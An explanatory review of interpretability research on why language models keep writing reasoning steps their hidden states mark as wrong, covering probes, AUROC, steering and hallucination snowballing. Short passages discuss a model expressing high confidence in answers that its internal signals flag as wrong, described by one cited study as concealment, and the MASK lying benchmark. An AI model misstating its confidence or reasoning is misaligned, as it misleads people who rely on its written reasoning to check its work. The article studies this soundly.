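# Why language models keep generating reasoning they internally represent as wrong

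## What it means for a model to represent a step as wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. When a model works through a problem in writing, it sometimes writes a false step and continues as if the step were true. In some of these cases, researchers can find information inside the model indicating that the step is wrong, or the model labels the step false when asked about it separately. Why the model continues anyway is an open research question, and it matters in practice because people read a model's written reasoning to check its work.

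Suppose a school needs 48 chairs for one hall and 37 for another, at 6 dollars each, and someone asks a model for the bill. The model writes "48 + 37 = 75", then "75 × 6 = 450", and answers 450 dollars. The multiplication is right, but the sum should be 85 and the bill 510 dollars. In a new conversation, the person asks only whether 48 + 37 equals 75, and the model answers no and gives 85.

Whether a model knew all along that a step was wrong depends on what "knew" means and on what happens inside the model between one word and the next.

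### How a model writes, one token at a time

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) write this in *Inside-Out* as P(a | q) = ∏ P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁), where q is the question and aᵢ is the answer's i-th token.

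After "48 + 37 =", the model might give "85" a probability of 0.6 and "75" a probability of 0.3, and random sampling could still pick "75". Every later probability then depends on that "75" as well as on the question. In ordinary generation, the model can't delete it. The model can add "wait, that should be 85", but it then has to continue from text that contains both numbers.

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers train a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that turn out well). *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls the whole reasoning text of one attempt a trace, and the trace up to a given step a prefix.

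Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a stack of layers around a shared channel. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. The first layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in; the next layer does the same with the updated vector, and so on up the stack (GPT-3 has 96 layers). This running vector is the residual stream. At token t, after layer L, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to L have added:

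h(L, t) = e(t) + Δ(1, t) + Δ(2, t) + … + Δ(L, t)

A hidden state is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. It may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The attention mechanism in each layer moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, which is how the 75 reaches the multiplication. Information moves only forwards, so nothing the model computes later can alter the hidden states that produced the 75.

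After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into scores for the next one. What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but it may have little effect on those scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews studies that recovered information from the residual stream that the next-token predictions do not show, including sentence structure and the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. It is therefore not unusual for a language model's hidden states to contain information that differs from what its text states.

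### Reading hidden states and changing them

Researchers read hidden states with probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train to pick out one property, such as correctness, while the model itself stays as it was. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve 100 competition mathematics problems, saved the hidden state at the last token of each trace, and labelled the trace by whether its final answer was wrong. They then fitted the formula

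p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

in which every number in the hidden state h gets a weight from w, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If a probe of this sort predicts errors on problems outside its training set, the hidden states contain an internal error signal. The label in this case belongs to the whole trace. A probe with such training could raise the alarm over the chair bill without pointing to the bad sum.

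The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random wrong case above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives two wrong steps scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right steps scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three right steps' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the probe ranks five of the six wrong-right pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Its accuracy can be lower than that. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it misses one error and raises one false alarm, so it labels only three of the five steps correctly.

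A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately, after the model is finished. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a probe recovered a linguistic property that was useless for the model's task. The probe may also be detecting something other than correctness. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe that detects only difficulty will score well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features alone. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model does not necessarily represent it.

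To find out what hidden states do, experimenters have to change them. Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the hidden states while the model writes, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one such vector by subtracting the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added it, a model completed "I hate you because" with a compliment. To test an internal error signal, an experimenter could subtract the direction that a probe has found and see whether the reasoning improves.

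Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of a model with those from another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter saves the states from a run on "The Louvre is in", pastes some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Pasting states from a good run into a bad one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the good behaviour, and pasting the other way tests whether they are necessary for it.

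### Three tests that all go by the name of knowing

Researchers who write that a model "knows" about its error may be reporting any of three quite different results.

In one sense, a model represents a step as wrong when a probe can decode the error, or the right value, from its hidden states. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, sums such as 327 + 471 and probed the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer. The model got half the sums in their data set wrong, but the probes still recovered the first digit of the true sum more than 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the hidden states hold partial, noisy information, which the probe cleans up, than that they hold a clear copy of the right answer.

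Another is that the model rejects the claim when asked about it separately, as in the second conversation about the chairs. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) report in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that GPT-4 said 9677 is not prime and justified this with 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new session, it said 13 does not divide 9677. They call this pattern hallucination snowballing, because the model makes further false claims to fit an earlier mistake.

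Finally, a model can represent a step as wrong in the sense that it corrects the same error when someone else appears to have made it. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the question is 1 + 1 and the model's own turn already contains the sentence "The answer is 3." The model stops there without correcting it. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model objects and answers 2. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot. Lack of knowledge cannot explain it, because only the apparent speaker differs between the two cases.

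A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. Suppose researchers probe the model at the equals sign in the chair calculation and find no trace of 85. The model could still reject 75 in a new conversation, because there it gets a second chance to calculate the sum, is prompted to check it, and has no earlier 75 of its own to stay consistent with. Its reply would show that it can reject 75 when asked, but not that it was already doing so while it wrote the bill.

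Conversely, a model may never generate an answer that a probe ranks as correct. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 factual questions to each of three open models and sampled 1,000 answers per question. For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. The probe also ranked answers better than the probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether a candidate was true. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge only relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the method ranks the correct answer first. By that definition, a model can know a fact when a probe scores the answers but not when its own token probabilities do.

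"Corrects the error" can mean that a model reaches the right final answer or that it fixes the false step in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies errors that experimenters injected into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics problems, rather than natural errors, which a model makes itself. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right but the false step stayed in the trace. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Grading only the final answer, as Tsui does, would therefore credit the models with many corrections that don't appear in their reasoning. The right answers alone don't show whether the model silently repaired the step or ignored its reasoning and solved the problem afresh.

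### Ignorance, deception and the question that remains

Generating a step the model represents as wrong differs from ignorance, which is a simpler failure, and from lying. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked models each trivia question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the model's errors on that question to missing knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they counted a wrong answer under a slightly different prompt as an error despite knowledge. Models made such errors in 4% to 24% of the cases where they had the knowledge. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, but hardly more than 3% of those caused by ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends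 the listener to accept it as true. The benchmark establishes a model's belief by asking neutral questions, much as the second conversation about the chairs does, so the false sum would arguably meet the first condition. It does not meet the second, because nobody gave the model a reason to want the school to pay 60 dollars too little, whereas the benchmark's test prompts include some reason to mislead, such as a product to promote or a press statement to write.

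It remains unclear which of the three tests the model would pass just after the 75, when it goes on to multiply. If the hidden states do carry information about the error at that point, we also need to explain why it doesn't change the next token. The information might arise too late, after the model has already written the digits. It might be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it, or it might affect the scores for the next token but be outweighed by the influence of the text already written.

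## What probes find in hidden states while a model reasons wrongly

Researchers have looked for an internal error signal in tasks ranging from a single addition to long solutions to competition problems. The evidence is clearest for additions, because researchers know the right answer and the exact token where the model has to start writing it. The longer the reasoning, the harder it is to tell what a probe is responding to.

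### Three-digit addition

Gemma 2 2B, a small model, made only 3,329 mistakes in about 320,000 three-digit additions, roughly 1%, and nearly all of them involved the hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues therefore chose their 800 sums to get an even mix of right and wrong answers, and their probes predicted only the hundreds digit. Some probes learned to predict the digit the model was about to write, and others learned to predict the correct digit.

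In the last few of the model's 26 layers, the best probes predicted the model's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. The model got half the sums right, so a probe that detected only the model's own answer would have matched the correct digit half the time. Even if the correct-digit probes made no mistakes on the sums the model got right, they must have predicted the correct digit for at least roughly 80% of the sums it got wrong.

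Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, since both numbers are in the prompt. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did not work well until much deeper in the network. If the sum probes had been adding the two numbers, they should have worked at layer 5 too.

One of the successful probes was also too simple to do much calculating. In the deeper layers, the hidden states for different digits lie roughly on a circle, so this probe uses two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, to find the angle of the hidden state h on that circle:

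θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

The circular probe spaces the digits a tenth of a full turn apart. It did about as well as a small neural network with 512 hidden units.

Sun and colleagues then built five error detectors. One compares the two predicted digits and flags an error when they differ, so it doesn't need labels for whether the model was right. Another is a single network trained to predict correctness directly. In the later layers, most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

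Those figures come from a set in which half the sums are wrong, which makes any detector look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on correct and incorrect sums alike, and the model gets its usual 1% of sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 errors and raise about 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would point to a real error.

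The probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, so in this task the information about the error is present before the model generates the wrong token. However, the detectors are near chance in the early layers, which leaves few layers that could still use the signal before the model picks a digit.

### The same sums inside word problems

The bill for the school chairs is closer to the problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. Sun and colleagues kept the problems that require only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation. In one of these problems, a baker has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour, and the model gives a total of 2,745 instead of the correct 2,645.

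Each trace contributed one equation, either the first wrong one or, if none was wrong, the first equation. Detectors trained on these equations reached between 80% and 90% accuracy, but wrong equations chosen this way tend to come later in the trace than right ones, so the detectors could have learned position. Detectors trained only on bare sums provide more convincing evidence. They reached about 85% on the same equations with no further training, and they could not have learned where errors fall in a trace because they had never seen a word problem. When the model wrote its reasoning in ordinary prose, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

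Sun and colleagues tested whether the model could fix its mistakes when the detector pointed to them. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step", followed by the equation up to the equals sign. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). It left all 22 correct steps unchanged under most wordings, but changed one when the message described the step as definitely wrong. The least effective message, written as if the model were admitting an addition error, led it to correct 6.2% of the wrong steps.

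The detector found many errors that the model failed to correct on a second attempt, even with an explicit hint and only one sum to redo. A partial trace of the right digit in the hidden states is evidently not enough for the model to produce the right number when asked.

### Where the signal sits in a written answer

Work on short answers had already found a similar mismatch. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four models from the Mistral and Llama families, using ten data sets, including trivia, mathematics and common-sense questions. Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues probed every position and found that the results depended heavily on which token they used.

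In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the sentence is right. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token. On mathematics, it had 0.72, 0.92 and 0.74. The signal is fairly strong before the model writes anything, weakens as the text goes on, and peaks at the exact answer.

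If the chairs example followed this pattern, the signal would be strongest at the token "75", which is one token too late to prevent the mistake but early enough to affect the multiplication that follows.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made little difference when the model usually answered correctly. When the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one only occasionally, it raised accuracy substantially. On the harder kinds of question, the gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. So the probe could often identify a right answer that the model rarely wrote. Gekhman and colleagues later built on this finding in their work on hidden knowledge.

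A probe trained on one task, when applied to another, rarely outperformed a simple check of the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific representations of truth rather than a universal one. If so, "the model knows it is wrong" may refer to quite different information in arithmetic and in trivia.

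### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again, so researchers can probe several answers within one trace. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut traces at such words so that each piece ended in an intermediate answer. They had another model judge whether that answer was right, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each piece. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its reasoning) and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

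For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the MATH competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Its scores were mostly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 were right. Probes trained on one of the two mathematics sets worked almost as well on the other. Their AUROC fell to 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic puzzles, which again suggests that the signal depends on the subject. A comparable probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training in long reasoning, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues take this as a hint that such training strengthens the signal.

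They also probed earlier positions, before the model had stated the intermediate answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end, and peaked at 79% at the answer. Most of the rise came at the very start and the very end. This pattern is more informative than the accuracy figures themselves, because about 77% of the intermediate answers in that data set were right, so a classifier that labelled every answer right would have scored nearly as well as the probe at its peak.

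To see whether the model uses the signal, Zhang and colleagues stopped its reasoning as soon as the probe scored an intermediate answer above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. At 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate. The model got roughly 82.5% right that way, compared with 87.4% with probe-based stopping at about the same number of tokens.

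Other groups have since obtained similar savings with probes that predict which answer the model will give. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that this kind of early stopping kept 98% of the accuracy with 26% fewer tokens, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports well-calibrated probes for the same purpose.

Early stopping shows that a model can keep checking an answer long after its hidden states indicate that the answer is right. As when a model continues from a wrong step, a probe can read the signal, but the signal doesn't change the text when it should. However, early stopping only saves computation on problems the model has already solved. It can't show that the signal would help with problems the model gets wrong, because stopping at a wrong answer doesn't correct it.

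### Predicting whether a whole trace is wrong

The boldest claim about hidden error signals comes from Yuan and colleagues, who argue that models detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in the result. They fitted their logistic probe, the one whose formula appeared earlier, by minimising

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / 2C

Here N is the number of training traces (100, one per problem), w holds the probe's weights, yᵢ is 1 if trace i ended in a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probe's estimate of yᵢ. The sum is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, and a small C (0.1 here) makes the penalty strong. The penalty is needed because the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, which gives the probe about twenty weights per training example, enough to fit the 100 labels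 by chance.

The researchers trained a separate probe at each of several layers and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. They trained each probe on four fifths of the problems, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. For five of the nine models, they also tested the chosen probe on 200 new problems.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
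|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not reported |

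The headline figure of 0.95 comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The other four score between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. The high cross-validated scores in the table for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models are weaker evidence of a very strong signal than they first appear. Choosing the best of many layers tends to inflate such scores, and the cross-validated score for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 to 0.72 when the probe was tested on new problems.

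For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe beat the simpler alternatives. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.72.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 after each trace. Its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. In 65% of the wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or 5 while the probe's estimated probability of an error was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues describe this as concealment, but the model may simply give nearly every trace a high rating. The ratings still predicted errors to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.67.

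A probe on the hidden state for the first step of the trace alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that read the text of the same step reached only 0.59. Yuan and colleagues infer that the model has information about its coming failure that its text does not reveal.

### Why these figures need caution

The first-step result comes from 89 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. The lower end is not far above the text classifier's 0.59. In the same comparison, the probe on the full trace reached only 0.80, not 0.95, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They divide 0.787 by 0.80 to say that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance. Using the 0.956 in the table instead would give 82%.

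The text classifier is also a weak baseline. It fits a logistic regression to word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, so it cannot follow an argument. One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows the kind of error it can miss. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model is asked how much milk the farmer collects in a week. It correctly finds 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and answers 7,800. The probe gives this trace an error score of 0.93, while the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. Anyone who reads the trace can also see the mistake, so a better text classifier might close much of the 0.20 gap between the probe and the word-count classifier. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a classifier using eleven features of the text came within 0.03 to 0.04 of a hidden-state probe.

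Some traces may have been labeled wrong only because they were cut off. Yuan and colleagues limited the reasoning to 512 tokens. A trace cut off at that limit has no final answer, so it would presumably count as wrong, and its last hidden state would come from the middle of a sentence. A probe could tell such a trace from a finished one without any information about errors. Unfinished traces would be one explanation for the suspicious result that the 72-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports this problem in a small model answering GSM8K problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

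A more general worry is that the probe detects difficulty and not errors. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the point precisely by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

Here λ is the share of wrong-right pairs in which both traces are attempts at the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within problems, because it is the same for every attempt. When each problem has only one trace, as in Yuan and colleagues' main test, λ is zero and the whole AUROC comes from comparing different problems. Difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC, however high. To show that this matters in practice, Bulut scored each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 attempts by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses nothing from the trace itself,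 and it reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Yuan and colleagues addressed this objection by generating five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing the probe's scores for wrong and right traces on the same problem. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. (Their text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match these values.) For the DeepSeek model, d was −0.30, so right traces got higher error scores on average, but with 14 usable problems this may well be chance.

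If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. So the probe for Qwen2.5-3B probably picks up something about the particular attempt, but far less than one would infer from the 0.95 figure. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong traces, so these estimates are rough.

The signal also does not carry over well to other subjects. When Yuan and colleagues applied their mathematics probes to multiple-choice science questions, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

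### A signal at step one and a signal that builds up

Suppose a probe produces an error score at each step as the model works out the bill for the chairs. If the score is already high before the model writes the false sum, "75", it can't be a reaction to that mistake. It might reflect the difficulty of the question, a misreading of it, or a poor plan. If the score starts low and jumps after "75", it could be a reaction to the mistake, but the jump could also have other causes, such as the model's uncertainty about what to write next.

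Yuan and colleagues found both patterns. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of wrong and right traces differed most at the first step, by 0.41. They call this pattern front-loaded and suggest that the model commits early to a flawed approach. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, a pattern they call accumulating. They labelled whole traces rather than individual steps, so it is unclear how often the first step already contained the mistake, or whether the growing gap in the 7B model followed the first false step.

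Probes can predict whether a model will succeed even before it generates its first word. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at the end of the question. On three sets of mathematics problems, balanced so that guessing would give 50%, the probes predicted success with 60% to 76% accuracy. At that point a probe can only forecast, and much of the forecast may come from the question itself. BERT, an older language model used as a text classifier, reached 69% on the Olympiad problems, where the probe on Llama reached 76%.

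Letting the probe see more of the reasoning improved its accuracy in some cases but not others. For Llama on the Olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token of reasoning and 75.9% after the last, hundreds of tokens later. For Llama on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it rose from 60% to 69%. For Mistral on AQuA, it stayed between about 54% and 67% until nine tenths of the text was written, then jumped to 80% at the end. This late jump fits the peak that Orgad and colleagues saw at the answer tokens, and doesn't look like a signal that grows steadily as mistakes accumulate.

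Probe performance can rise or fall over the course of a reasoning trace without any change in what the model represents, because the mix of problems changes. Hard problems tend to produce longer traces, so they make up more of the sample at later positions. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that success was highly predictable after only a few reasoning tokens, and attributed a drop in accuracy on harder questions to this change in the sample.

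The earliest signals also predict success poorly when the problem is held constant. Bulut reconstructed an experiment that had predicted success from the first four tokens. The AUROC was 0.85 across problems, close to the original result, but 0.50, or chance, between attempts at the same problem.

Kirin found a more durable signal slightly later. It tested a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, using artificial logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because both answers in a pair were to the same question. But a word-count classifier did just as well on the same 48 tokens, so the information was also in the visible text. Both classifiers mostly detected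 answers that would soon reach a hasty, wrong conclusion. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs, a result too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

### Finding the first wrong step

To correct the chair bill, a model would need a signal that singles out "48 + 37 = 75" as the step to revise. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tested for such a signal on benchmarks that label every step of a solution. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, a plain linear probe separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.68. It identified the first wrong step in only 24% of cases, compared with 46% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. On PRM800K, another set of mathematics solutions, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 and identified the first wrong step in 69% of cases.

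Alvarez and Baheri also trained a more elaborate detector that reads the sequence of hidden states over the whole solution. Its AUROC on ProcessBench was 0.75, and it found the first error in 34% of cases. When they trained it on hidden states from one of three models and tested it on another, its AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59. This is expected, since different models can store the same information in different directions, but it means that each model needs its own detector.

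The solutions in these benchmarks were written and labeled in advance, so the hidden states come from a model reading a solution rather than writing its own. The results therefore don't show whether the first error is equally detectable while a model is writing. The ProcessBench results suggest that even a model able to use everything a linear probe can find might detect an error without being able to identify which step to return to.

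## Whether the signal is recognition of an error or a forecast of failure

A probe that predicts a trace will fail, but doesn't identify the step that made it fail, may be responding to something other than the mistake. Suppose a probe gives the chair bill a high error score. The hidden states may encode that 48 + 37 is not 75, or only that the model often gets this kind of problem wrong. When a question depends on a remembered fact, such as a politician's birthplace, they may reflect how little the model has stored about that person. The probe may also have picked up a feature visible in the text, such as an unusually short solution.

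Any of these would give an AUROC well above 0.5. They differ in when the signal should appear and in which errors the probe should miss.

| What the probe responds to | When the signal should appear | Errors the probe should miss |
|---|---|---|
| A specific wrong step | When the model writes the step, or is about to | Errors the model could not detect even if asked |
| A hard problem | From the end of the question onwards | Slips on easy problems |
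| Weak recall of a fact | When the model needs the fact | False facts that the model recalls strongly |
| Features of the visible text | When the telltale words appear | Errors in ordinary-looking text |

### Why an early signal is a forecast

When tokens are sampled at random, a model could complete "48 + 37 =" with 85 in one run and 75 in another. The hidden state at the equals sign is the same in both runs, so a probe that reads it must give them the same score. At most, that score estimates how likely a mistake is. It can't be recognition of the mistake, because only one of the runs will contain it.

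The usual way of training a probe on long traces makes it a forecaster in any case. Researchers label every step of a trace with the correctness of its final answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, published in October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues prove that the best possible probe under this training outputs

g(h) = E[V(t) | h]

at step t. Here h stands for the hidden states up to that step, and V(t) is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from there. A false step lowers V(t), but so does a hard problem or a poor plan, and the probe's training gives it no reason to separate them.

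A mistake can exist before the model writes it. If the software always picks the most probable token and that token is wrong, the hidden state at the equals sign already determines the error. The digit-comparing detector in Sun and colleagues' addition study gives this kind of early signal, flagging a particular wrong digit one token before the model writes it. An early signal is therefore compatible with an early mistake, but showing that the mistake already existed takes separate evidence.

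Probes can make good forecasts even when there is no mistake to detect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed models at the end of the question, before any reasoning, on about 4,000 competition problems with known student results and model success rates. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students found a problem and 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model solved it. A classifier given only the question's words reached 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for model success. The hidden states therefore contain an estimate of how hard a problem is for that particular model, beyond what the classifier could get from the wording.

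The linear probe's forecast became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. On mathematics problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B got 87% right at its low reasoning setting and 92% at its high one, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A forecast would be expected to get worse in this way, since more of the outcome depends on the reasoning that follows the question. But a small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high setting, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present in a form that is harder to extract with a linear probe.

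Difficulty also explains much of what probes detect in the first words of the reasoning. On 1,164 logic puzzles, Kirin compared a probe on the first 48 tokens with a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. The probe had an AUROC of 0.683 and the baseline 0.681.

When comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe succeeded mainly if the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. It ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others, which is close to chance. Reaching a conclusion early often leads to an error, but it is not itself an error.

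Even a measure with no training on right and wrong answers can predict correctness. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the hidden states move from one token to the next:

S = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ Σₗ W(l, t) · ‖h(l, t) − h(l, t − 1)‖

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and the weights W are larger for layers that change the residual stream more at token t. Correct answers from reasoning models tended to have higher values of S, especially in mathematics and physics. The difference was much weaker in history and law, and in models without training in long reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, S remained predictive among traces of similar length. Furuya and Tanimura interpret S as a sign of how much internal computation takes place. The formula does not use the truth or falsity of any particular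 step, so predicting failure does not require a representation of error.

### Traces that fail at a single step

A fairer test of recognition would use traces that were going well until one step ruined them. To find such traces, Subhnil and colleagues gave about 36,000 hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and collected 144,000 traces from each. They returned to points along each wrong trace, usually every second step, and had the model finish the solution 8 or 16 times from each point. The share of these continuations, which they call rollouts, that end in a correct answer estimates V(t).

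A low share at one point does not prove that the trace has failed for good, because the model may recover a little later. They therefore take the best value at the current step or any later one:

V*(t) = max V(t′), over all t′ ≥ t

A trace counts as lost from the first step where V* is 0.1 or less. In a capability gap, V* is that low before the model writes anything. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, but the final answer is wrong. In the remaining wrong traces, V* starts above 0.1, and the fatal step is the one where it first falls to 0.1 or less.

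Suppose a model sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error in step 4 and builds on it in step 5. From the question alone, 5 of 8 rollouts succeed. With 8 rollouts after each step, the number of successes after steps 1 to 5 is 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0, respectively. Step 2 isn't fatal, because 3 of 8 rollouts succeed after step 3, so V* is still 0.375 at step 2. V* drops to zero at step 4, so the sign error is the fatal step.

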